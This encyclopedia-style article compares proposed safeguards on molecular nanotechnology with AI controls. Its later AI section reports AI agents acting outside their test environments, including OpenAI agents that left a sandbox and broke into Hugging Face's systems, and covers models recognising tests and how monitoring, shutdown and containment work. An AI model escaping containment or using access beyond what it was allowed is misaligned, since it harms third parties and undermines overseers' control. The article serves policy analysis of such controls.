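# Controls on molecular nanotechnology and their comparison with controls on AI

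## What molecular nanotechnology is and what people feared from it

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is a proposed way of building products of any size by placing molecules one after another under a program's control. Its advocates also call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea in a 1981 journal article and explained it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book centres on a machine called an assembler. No assembler exists, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could build one.

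Drexler began by contrasting two styles of technology. What he called bulk technology, which includes both chipping flint and making silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers. Even a transistor of the mid-1980s held trillions of atoms. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually, at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chip-makers at the time measured their parts in micrometres, which are a thousand times larger.

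His evidence that such a thing is possible came from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that move along a strand of RNA and link amino acids into a protein in the order the strand encodes, much as early automatic machine tools cut metal to a pattern on punched tape. Drexler took ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can follow a program and build complex molecules. Ribosomes do not show whether designed machines could do the same with harder materials and at industrial speed.

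The word "nanotechnology" has since changed meaning. Most of what firms now sell under the name is nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, which have useful properties at scales below about 100 nanometres and involve no programmable assembly. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that reviewed the field, found that the 2015 US federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology research, but it found no focused programme anywhere aimed at molecular nanotechnology (MNT). It also knew of no argument that the other forms of nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, and the fears described below concern only MNT.

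### Assemblers, replicators and nanofactories

An assembler is a molecular machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules. In 1986, Drexler described one as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints at length. A device behind the box reads a tape and triggers the arm's movements. Conveyors bring up molecules, the arm presses each one against the unfinished workpiece, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler assumed the arm would do this a million times a second, which he thought modest because a fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second.

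An assembler placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Making anything large enough to hold in a practical amount of time would therefore take very many assemblers, and the obvious way to get them is to have them build each other.

A replicator is a machine that can copy itself. To turn an assembler into one, Drexler added a tape with the full instructions, a tape reader, chemical processors, some extra arms and a small computer. He put the total at under 150 million atoms, then rounded it up to a billion to leave a margin. A replicator that carries its own instructions and can build without outside control is an autonomous replicator, the kind that has worried people most. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to promote and prepare for the technology, later explained that the early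 designs looked like organisms because his 1981 article took biological machinery as its model.

By 1992 Drexler had a different design, the nanofactory. It is a fixed system of specialised molecular tools, none of which can copy itself. In Freitas and Merkle's description, mill-like mechanisms first join small molecules from a feedstock solution into blocks about a micrometre across. Larger manipulators then join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on through ten stages, producing an object of about a kilogram in roughly an hour. This process is called convergent assembly. Drexler illustrated it with a car. If robots built the car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller pieces, ten levels of assembly would reach down to molecules.

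This design has no free-living replicator. The tiny fabricators inside a nanofactory stop working when unplugged, so nothing can escape and breed. Exponential growth is still possible, however, because a nanofactory that can make all its own components can make another nanofactory. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler estimated that a metre-scale factory could make the parts for a second one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. The change of design therefore does a lot to address the fear of an accident, but much less to address the fear of deliberate misuse by an owner.

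### The doubling sum

Much of the alarm about MNT goes back to one piece of arithmetic in Drexler's book. A replicator of a billion atoms, working at a million atoms a second, copies itself in 1,000 seconds, a little over a quarter of an hour. Ten hours contain 36 such periods. If only the original machine did any building, it would leave 36 copies. But every copy builds too, so the population doubles each time:

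1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → … → 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines after ten hours.

These 69 billion machines would be hard to see. If each consists of a billion carbon atoms, together they weigh a little over a milligram. The mass passes a tonne after about eighteen hours, which agrees with Drexler's remark that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. If the doubling continued at the same rate, the mass would exceed that of the Earth before the end of the second day.

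Drexler himself said this growth would not continue, because the bottle of chemicals in his example would run dry long before then. Each doubling needs about as much raw material as all the earlier ones together, so a population can seem to have plenty just one generation before it runs out. Energy and heat set further limits. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 million joules, whatever machine is used. A kilogram of replicators living on air and sunlight, and doubling every 1,000 seconds, would therefore need at least 33 kilowatts, which is the strongest sunlight falling on about 33 square metres. Real machinery would need more. Drexler guessed in 2015 that making things from such common materials would take five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy, and the excess would have to leave as heat. Replicators of this sort could keep doubling at that rate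 only while spread very thinly.

Machines that broke down plants would have a richer supply, but digesting whatever they met would require harder chemistry. The figure of 1,000 seconds is best read as the growth rate under ideal conditions. Bacteria do not cover the Earth, even though they can double about as fast in a good broth.

### Four dangers

The earliest fear, and still the best known, was that replicators could accidentally multiply out of control. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells crowding out real vegetation, and tough artificial "bacteria" spreading like pollen and reducing the biosphere to dust in days. He concluded in 1986 that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." People in the field nicknamed this danger the gray goo problem, and Freitas later gave it the more exact name global ecophagy, meaning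 the eating of the living environment.

Later writers, Drexler among them, came to think the accident very unlikely. Freitas and Merkle quote a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit group, of five capabilities that a gray goo machine would have to combine in one tiny package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment;
- a shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
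- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them;
- metabolism, to break down random chemicals into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into new machines.

Of the five capabilities, a nanofactory needs only a version of the last, and nobody would add the other four by mistake. The Center therefore concluded that molecular manufacturing carries no risk of producing gray goo by accident. This is a strong claim about machines nobody has built, and it comes from people who wanted the technology developed. The reasoning is sound, but it covers only accidents. The Center accepted that somebody might combine all five capabilities on purpose, and that the laws of physics do not appear to rule out such a machine. Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether gray goo is possible even in principle.

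People could deliberately misuse MNT without making goo. A factory that makes more factories from common materials would let a small group produce ordinary weapons cheaply and in quantity. Open Philanthropy guessed that new kinds of drones, and centrifuges for enriching uranium, would be among the most worrying products. MNT could therefore weaken controls on other technologies, such as uranium enrichment, that depend on some piece of equipment being hard to make. The Center saw almost no military or commercial use for goo itself, but thought it could be used for blackmail. It also worried about hobbyists of the sort who release computer viruses, because once a skilled person has published a working design, people with much less skill can modify and release it.

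The argument about an arms race is the most developed of the four. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud, a University of Maryland researcher, used a distinction from nuclear strategy between two kinds of instability. An arms race is unstable if a side can gain a real advantage by surging ahead of its rival, and a crisis is unstable if it can gain one by striking or mobilising first. Gubrud thought that self-replicating production would cause both kinds of instability.

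He bases his case for the first instability on the same doubling calculation. If the machines copy themselves every fifteen minutes, each generation that a country loses at the start roughly doubles its disadvantage, so a delay of one hour leaves it behind by about sixteen to one. Since even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike, no government could safely wait to see whether its rival had really begun. The lead would not last, because growth slows for both sides as matter and energy run short, perhaps within hours. The second instability would then set in, because the two forces would be packed closely together in the oceans and in orbit, and the closer opposing weapons are to each other, the more a side would gain from a surprise attack everywhere at once.

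The strength of this argument depends on the speeds assumed. Fifteen-minute copying and a build-up completed in a day are figures for mature machines, and Gubrud allowed that early systems would be slower and would need special feedstocks and controlled surroundings. If doubling takes weeks, an hour's delay makes almost no difference, and a rival has time to notice and respond. The argument also assumes that competitors are nearly level, which Gubrud expected because the enabling research was spread over many countries. He added that in 1997 there was no race to build assemblers and that nobody was close to having one.

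Oppression remains a danger if one state wins outright, or if a government turns the technology on its own people. Drexler pointed out in 1986 that police have no use for a nuclear bomb but much use for listening devices, drugs and other flexible instruments of control, which molecular machines could supply cheaply. Rulers have also always needed their subjects as workers and soldiers. A state with replicators and capable AI could do without them, and would have one less practical reason to treat them tolerably. Gubrud worried similarly about populations left without work, and listed mass deportation and genocide among the grimmer possibilities.

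The ranking of these fears has changed over time. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. In a paper that same year, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center argued that weapons would be easier to build than goo and more likely to attract investment. This makes control harder, because good engineering can do a lot to prevent accidents but little to stop a government that wants the weapons.

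### The pairing with artificial intelligence

Freitas and Merkle trace the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which also compares the dangers of replicators with those of AI. In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler describes replicating assemblers and thinking machines as two basic threats to people and to life on Earth. He argues that living things are far from the limits of what is physically possible, so machines might surpass them in reproducing or in thinking. He also argues that an owner could use either technology to infiltrate and govern a territory, which bombs cannot do, as well as to destroy it.

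Eleven years later, Gubrud also paired AI with nanotechnology, writing of "artificial general intelligence" alongside assemblers. He argued that any arms industry fully automated by AI would be as destabilising as one based on replicators. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose circle later made the phrase popular, acknowledges in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Gubrud used it first.

By 2015 AI had a technical research agenda for safe development but MNT did not, according to Open Philanthropy's interview with Drexler, in which Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, also took part. Drexler's explanation was that small-scale chemistry and mechanical devices create no risk of large unintended consequences, so any dangerous product would have to be made intentionally. AI researchers could not rule out large unintended consequences from their systems.

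The comparison uses three terms from present-day AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

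The proposals for controlling MNT rely on six kinds of check, each with at least a rough counterpart for AI:

- safety limits that designers build into the machines and the laboratories;
- guidelines that researchers and firms adopt for themselves;
- control of materials, equipment and knowledge;
- a lead for responsible developers, together with defences against dangerous machines;
- treaties, with some means of verifying that the parties keep them;
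- a moratorium on the research, or a decision to give it up.

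## Safety limits built into the machines and laboratories

Engineers can try to prevent runaway replication by designing machines that are incapable of it. Drexler took this approach in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, and Freitas and Merkle later collected the proposals and added many of their own. Nobody has tested any of them on a molecular replicator, because no such replicator exists. The arguments for them are based on arithmetic and on precedents from computing and biology.

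### Limits on copying

The simplest limit is a counter. The original machine carries a number, and each time it makes a copy, the copy inherits the number and both machines reduce it by one. Machines stop copying when their number reaches zero. A counter that starts at 20 lets one machine become at most 2²⁰ machines, or about a million. If each contained a billion carbon atoms, together they would weigh about twenty billionths of a gram. A built-in termination date sets a similar limit using a clock.

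A copying error can break a counter that limits replication. Machines with working counters stop copying themselves, while any line with a broken counter keeps multiplying, so machines with the fault come to dominate the population. Freitas and Merkle recognised this problem for any subsystem meant to prevent evolution. They recommended spreading the controls over many sites in the machine, so that a copy built without them would not work.

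Another approach is to make the replicator depend on something it cannot find in nature. Freitas and Merkle call this a vitamin architecture, where a "vitamin" is any part that the replicator needs but cannot make. Their proposed assembler would need only acetylene and one kind of vitamin molecule. Researchers have created a similar dependence in a species of gut bacterium by removing its gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The altered bacteria survive in the gut, where thymidine is available, and die within 72 hours outside it.

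The example also shows that how tightly a replicator is confined depends on the chemical it needs. Thymidine occurs naturally in guts, so removing the gene confines the bacteria to guts in general. An artificial compound would confine a replicator more tightly if its supplier controlled the stock and nobody else could make the compound. The second condition would be hard to guarantee if machines could build molecules to order.

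Broadcast architecture keeps the instructions outside the replicator. A central computer holds the plans and sends out simple commands one at a time, perhaps as pressure pulses in the surrounding fluid. Many small constructors carry out each command together. They store no plan of their own, so they stop when the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle trace part of the idea to a 1980 NASA study of a self-copying lunar factory, which workers on Earth could have directed by remote control. They also compare the architecture to a living cell, where the nucleus sends RNA messages to as many as ten million ribosomes.

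Freitas and Merkle call such a system "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot act alone. They list another advantage, that an operator can quickly redirect the constructors to build something new. This flexibility is also the weak point, because the operator could have them build a machine that does carry its own plans. Encrypting the broadcast would keep strangers from issuing commands, but it would not stop a legitimate operator with bad intentions.

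If a replicator must store its own blueprint, designers can encrypt it so that a single copying error turns the whole decoded plan into nonsense and the machine builds nothing useful. Genes stay mostly readable after such an error, which allows evolution to proceed by small changes. The replicator can also calculate a checksum, a number derived from the entire blueprint, and compare it with the correct value before building. If the two differ, Freitas and Merkle propose that it halt construction, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself.

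Both devices are meant to prevent evolution, which needs multiplication, inheritance and variation. A useful replicator must have the first two, so the designers concentrate on eliminating variation. Freitas and Merkle point out that the mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, by contrast wanted to know how machines could evolve to become more complicated. His design could therefore survive some mutations.

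### Voting among copies

Chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* puts great weight on redundancy, the use of more components than a task requires so that the system still works when some fail. Suppose that copying a set of instructions introduces an error once in a million times. A replicator could carry three copies and follow whatever at least two of them agree on. The vote can fail only if two or more copies are wrong. If *p* is the chance of an error in one copy, the chance of that is

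3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² when *p* = 10⁻⁶.

Producing the 69 billion machines in Drexler's ten-hour example would take about 69 billion copyings. About 69,000 of these would introduce an error if the replicators used a single set of instructions, but with three sets and a vote among them, the expected number of failures drops to about 0.2.

This calculation multiplies *p* by *p*, which is correct only if the three copies fail independently. Suppose one error in a thousand has a cause common to all three, such as a faulty reading device. The vote then fails about once in 10⁹ copyings, more than 300 times as often as before, and the expected number of failures rises to about 70. Adding more copies would not help, because the common fault would spoil those too.

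To deal with shared flaws, Drexler proposed design diversity, in which differently designed components do the same job. This guards against a mistake in any one design but is less useful against defects in the machinery that does the building. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix's warning that a misbuilt robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault, "even with an unchanged blueprint". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change to DNA. A vote among copies of the blueprint would miss such a defect because all the copies would be correct.

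Freitas and Merkle reprint Drexler's estimate that a stiff assembler arm could limit building errors to one in a trillion operations. At that rate, about one in a thousand machines of a billion atoms each would contain a misplaced atom. Most of these defects would probably do nothing or stop the machine working. Freitas and Merkle argue that engineered designs, unlike evolved ones, break easily, so a random change is unlikely to produce another working replicator. This seems plausible but depends on the design. Yudkowsky wanted engineers to audit each design against the errors it was likely to suffer, which they cannot do until someone produces a complete design.

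### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

Drexler expected people to keep inventing things while experts worked out which replicators were safe. His proposal in chapter 11 therefore separates inventing from manufacturing and assigns a different machine to each.

For manufacturing, he proposed the limited assembler, which has built-in constraints on its use. It could be able to make only one product, or many products but not a replicator. The public could then have the goods without having a general-purpose assembler.

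For inventing he proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, which lets information in and out but keeps assemblers and whatever they build inside. He imagined a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. At one end is a sphere of concentric layers, with fine wires running through them to carry power and signals. From the outside inwards, the layers are:

- sensors that detect any attempt to open or puncture the sphere;
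- a thick shell of diamond composite, strong enough to contain an explosion;
- thermal insulation;
- a peppercorn-sized demolition charge of metal and oxidiser, with electrical igniters;
- a smaller composite shell;
- more sensors, which detect anything trying to get out;
- a workspace no wider than a human hair, with room for millions of assemblers.

If either set of sensors detected a breach, it would trigger the charge. The charge would burn in a fraction of a second and heat the workspace beyond the melting point of any material, while the diamond shell held in the pressure. Each sensor layer would contain many layers, so a gap in one would not matter. Drexler thought that even hobbyists could safely experiment with aggressive replicators in such a laboratory.

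The plan has two gaps. Assemblers build the laboratory, so it cannot protect anyone while researchers are still making the first assemblers. The seal prevents accidental escapes during research, but designs can still leave through the wires. A researcher could perfect a dangerous replicator inside, keep the file and build the machine elsewhere if he had the means. Drexler wanted a public safety review before limited assemblers made any new design, but this works only if nobody outside has an unlimited assembler.

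### A larger catalogue, and a way to avoid the problem

By 2004 the list of possible controls was long. Freitas and Merkle mapped 137 properties of a replicator that a designer can vary, grouped into 12 dimensions under four headings: inputs, structure, function and outputs. The properties include where the instructions are stored, how many "vitamins" (parts it cannot make itself) the machine needs, whether it can move, and whether its offspring can reproduce. Combining the possible values gives more than 10⁷⁰ theoretical kinds of replicator, and researchers have studied few of them.

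*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), a voluntary code that adopted many of these designs, described each of the map's 137 properties as a possible point for identifying a replicator, building in a safety feature or deactivating the machine. Freitas and Merkle went further and claimed that dozens of added safeguards could make the probability of a malfunction "arbitrarily low". But this has the same weakness as the vote among three copies, because twenty safeguards that all depend on one sensor or one overlooked assumption may be little better than a single safeguard.

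In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers do not need self-replicating assemblers, because nanofactories can do the same work and still let production grow exponentially.

Safeguards such as a counter or a vitamin requirement add something to a replicator that its builder might prefer to leave out. According to Drexler, the factory is simpler and more efficient than a replicator, so a manufacturer who cares only about cost would choose the safe design anyway. Nobody has built either machine, so the cost comparison is still theoretical.

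### What the designers conceded

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources or consume them. These properties describe how the machine behaves when its builder wants it to be safe. Jacobstein added that the phrase is relative, because such designs are safe compared with replicators that lack redundant controls, and no technology is absolutely safe.

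He also acknowledged that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that a capable terrorist group might, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator to survive in the wild. Such a builder could leave out the counter and the encryption instead of having to defeat them. Freitas and Merkle wanted national and international law to prohibit unsafe designs. They proposed defences as a fallback against lawbreakers and rogue states, an idea Drexler had developed and called active shields.

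### Whether such limits can hold for AI

With AI, built-in limits may fail even when the builder wants them to work. The designer of a replicator would specify its behaviour in advance, so a dangerous machine would differ from its blueprint, and a checksum or a vote could detect the difference. AI developers do not specify a model's behaviour in this way. They choose the data, the training method and the rewards, and then test the model to find out what it does. A model may therefore behave badly even if it is an exact copy of the one they meant to run, and a checksum or a vote would not detect the problem.

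Freitas and Merkle include the ability to learn from the environment among their 137 properties, and they warn that a replicator becomes less safe as it gathers information from more varied sources. They could recommend leaving that ability out, but an AI developer cannot omit it because learning from varied sources is what makes the product useful.

Testing also misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and that the company suspended access. AI agents acted outside their test environments several times in 2026, and in July agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

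These cases bear on the idea of a sealed laboratory. Drexler's sphere had to contain matter, and its designer could calculate how hot the charge must burn. A sandbox, the restricted computing environment in which developers test a model, has to contain a system that may be good at finding software flaws, including the sandbox's own. Containment therefore has to improve with each new model. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its own strongest models attack the containment to test it.

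Two months earlier, on 28 September, OpenAI had said more about what containment should demonstrate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in some other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that a safety case for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity appear at each level of capability.

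The guidelines cover containment, monitoring, and training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could reach, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop. Drexler's laboratory did not need this last measure, because a replicator would behave differently under observation only if someone had built it to.

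One OpenAI recommendation resembles Phoenix's warning about the misbuilt arm. Developers use models to generate training data for other models and to grade them, so a fault in one model could pass to the next without anyone changing the code. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model (one that does not act as its developers intended) and undo the effects. Its guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

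Developers can watch, interrupt and retrain an AI, unlike an escaped replicator. A model running in the developer's data centre resembles a constructor in a broadcast architecture in that it depends on outside equipment and stops when the operator cuts it off. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research task having its own shutdown mechanism.

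Stopping a model quickly is useful only if somebody notices the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

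Some evidence also supports retraining. OpenAI wrote new tests based on its long-running model's failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Engineers would not have this chance to correct replicators already loose in the environment.

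All these results come from the company itself, and replays of known incidents are an easier test than new ones. The September case is better evidence, although there too the alert came after the model had got past a barrier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A competitor could avoid this extra computing by not monitoring its models.

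A more serious doubt is whether monitoring will keep working. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company's leaders have proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The test at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open who would enforce this.

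Only whoever controls the hardware can also interrupt the model running on it. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, other people can remove its safeguards and retrain it for their own purposes. The developer can no longer switch it off, so the comparison with broadcast architecture no longer holds. Like an autonomous replicator, a published model comes with everything needed to run it except hardware and power.

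## Professional guidelines and self-regulation

Built-in safeguards help only if designers choose to include them. In 1999 a group around the Foresight Institute tried to make that choice a professional duty by writing a code of conduct, the Foresight Guidelines, although the profession barely existed. The group modeled the code on the rules that biologists set in the mid-1970s for their own work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The guidelines reached their sixth version in 2006.

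### How the Guidelines were written

Twelve people worked out the first version of the guidelines during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The sponsors were the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small foundation that does research towards MNT. The group included Drexler, Ralph Merkle, Neil Jacobstein and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Both sponsors wanted the technology developed, and the group agreed that controls should not prevent its responsible development.

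The group was slow to publish. Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, but members were still debating whether the text was ready in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read magazine article on the dangers of self-replicating technologies. Foresight invited Joy to a discussion of version 3.6 the next month. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7, which Foresight put on the web that June with instructions for endorsing it.

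For version 4, in 2004, Jacobstein turned the rules into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and government policy. He took the idea from industrial quality programmes, in which organisations regularly assess themselves. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. The professional and industry cards have eight items each, for a maximum score of 40, and the government card has eleven, for a maximum of 55. Draft version 6 followed in April 2006, on the morning a Foresight associate spoke at a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology.

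Claims about the effectiveness of voluntary rules became stronger between 2004 and 2006. The 2004 text describes "soft law", meaning professional norms without legal force, as possibly as effective as hard law in some instances. The 2006 draft describes it as "at least as effective" at preventing unsafe practices, although nobody had built anything in the meantime that could test either claim.

### What the rules required

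Version 3.7 contains seven development principles, and only the first uses the word "must": artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The others are softer recommendations to avoid evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system, copy information without error, limit the spread of replicating systems and make those systems traceable. Under a separate list of design rules, replication systems should also generate audit trails, so that an investigator could later find out what had copied itself and when.

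Under the access rule, which is the most ambitious, holders of the technology should, whenever possible, supply the capability to develop molecular manufacturing only to responsible actors who have agreed to use the Guidelines. Finished products that satisfy the rules need no such restriction. Firms and governments that refuse to follow responsible principles should find it harder to get access to intellectual property, technology and markets. This could give even a selfish developer a reason to comply, but only if compliant developers have something the others need and cannot get elsewhere.

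Jacobstein revised the rules in version 4 to reflect Phoenix and Drexler's case for nanofactories. The new scorecards award marks for designs that use no self-replicating machines. They allow exceptions only in "approved and controlled circumstances", but do not specify who gives the approval.

Rothblatt (2006), a lawyer and entrepreneur writing in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, objected that the scorecards attach no consequence to any score. She also found it odd that nearly half of the rules concern self-replication, which the drafters considered unnecessary and unlikely. Finally, she argued from her legal experience that the drafters' wish for penalties tailored to each kind of risk conflicted with their wish for as little regulation as possible, because detailed rules tend to grow long.

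### Enforcement and the insurance proposal

Foresight hoped the Guidelines would eventually become specific enough to serve as the basis for law. It suggested that later versions might rely on laboratory certification, random open inspections, pressure from professional societies, insurance requirements and stiff penalties. It expected enforcement to be imperfect, but thought unpredictable inspections followed by swift and predictable punishment would still deter people. It warned that overly strict rules would drive the research underground.

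Certification needs agreed definitions, because an inspector has to know what counts as a replicator or a nanosystem. Foresight joined the international effort to write nanotechnology standards in July 2005. Three years later, the standards body had still not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology", according to Foresight's account.

Joy suggested the insurance requirement, which the Guidelines compare to car insurance. A developer would have to buy cover before starting work. Because the insurer would have to pay for an accident, it would charge less to developers who followed the rules and would have a financial reason to check that they did. The version 3.7 principles offer insurance discounts to organisations that certify their compliance, but they list compulsory insurance only as a possible later measure. A developer who is free to go uninsured has little reason to comply for the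 sake of a discount.

Compulsory cover would also work badly for the largest accidents. If a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. But if the policy pays out at most a billion dollars, the insurer expects to lose only $100,000 a year and will set its premium at around that level. A 20 per cent discount would save the developer about $20,000 a year, which is less than the salary of one safety engineer. The insurer would also have no past claims to help it estimate the odds. Insurance could still encourage care over ordinary accidents, such as a worker inhaling harmful particles.

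### The model: Asilomar and the NIH rules

The episode that Foresight took as its model began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz dropped the plan. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the worry grew after 1973, when John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog DNA in bacteria. This meant that dangerous genes could probably be cloned in the same way.

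In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. They asked only for caution in experiments that joined other animal DNA to plasmids.

Scientists generally observed this pause, although nobody had the power to enforce it. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, which *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) dates to 24–27 February 1975. The participants agreed that every experiment's design should include containment as strict as the estimated risk required. Physical containment meant specially equipped laboratories and trained staff, while biological containment meant using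 weakened bacteria that could live only in the laboratory. The designers of replicators later copied the idea of biological containment. A few experiments remained forbidden.

In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, issued the rules as guidelines. They were binding on research that the NIH funded, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* explains, and the agency could enforce them through its control of the money. They did not cover private companies, but Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, reports that many companies chose to submit their work for NIH review and that standard licensing agreements came to require compliance. He called the system the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century, though he had a stake in that judgement as one of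 the twelve people at Monterey.

Yi's account of the race to clone the insulin gene is less flattering. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March before destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory then reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

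The same race also provides evidence that the rules had some force. They required cloning of human insulin DNA to be done in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Boyer had just founded the company Genentech, which gave him a commercial reason to ignore the rules, but he had seen breaches derail other projects, so he looked for a method that would not need such a laboratory.

Over the following years the NIH exempted many experiments and delegated more of the reviewing, because experience suggested that the risks were small. Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, wrote that nobody had documented a public health hazard from recombinant DNA in the 34 years since Asilomar. Biologists had also learned that organisms had been exchanging DNA naturally for millions of years. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had supported the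 moratorium, but *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that he came to regret this and campaigned against any legislation.

This good outcome makes Asilomar a weaker precedent than the Guidelines suggest. Jacobstein listed it under the heading "Successful Precedent" and wrote that the NIH rules had achieved their intended effect. But if the experiments were nearly harmless, the public would have been safe with or without the rules. The episode shows that scientists can agree on restrictions and keep to them reasonably well for a few years. It provides little evidence about whether such restrictions would contain something dangerous, where a single breach like the one in San Francisco might matter.

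Critics have complained more about the subjects that the conference left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by excluding two, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but did not. Commercial interests also received little attention. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was in force. When a colleague asked Cohen about the application at the conference, he refused to discuss it.

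Lewis defends the narrow agenda, arguing that science could answer the question of containment, while a wider meeting would probably have settled nothing and delayed the research. But he wonders whether a parallel series of public discussions would have softened later disputes. Reynolds agrees that self-regulation had this drawback. It worked so smoothly that Americans heard little about genetically modified food until the late 1990s, and opponents were then able to take the lead in the debate.

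### Who adopted the Guidelines

One company, the nanotechnology firm Zyvex, publicly endorsed version 3.7. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), its head, Jim Von Ehr, said it "fully supports the Guidelines". Two of Zyvex's senior scientists had helped to prepare them, and Merkle was working there. Von Ehr also wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to fund advanced nanotechnology only by developers who pledged to follow the guidelines. This would have given funders the kind of control the NIH has over its grant recipients, but no funder is known to have adopted the condition.

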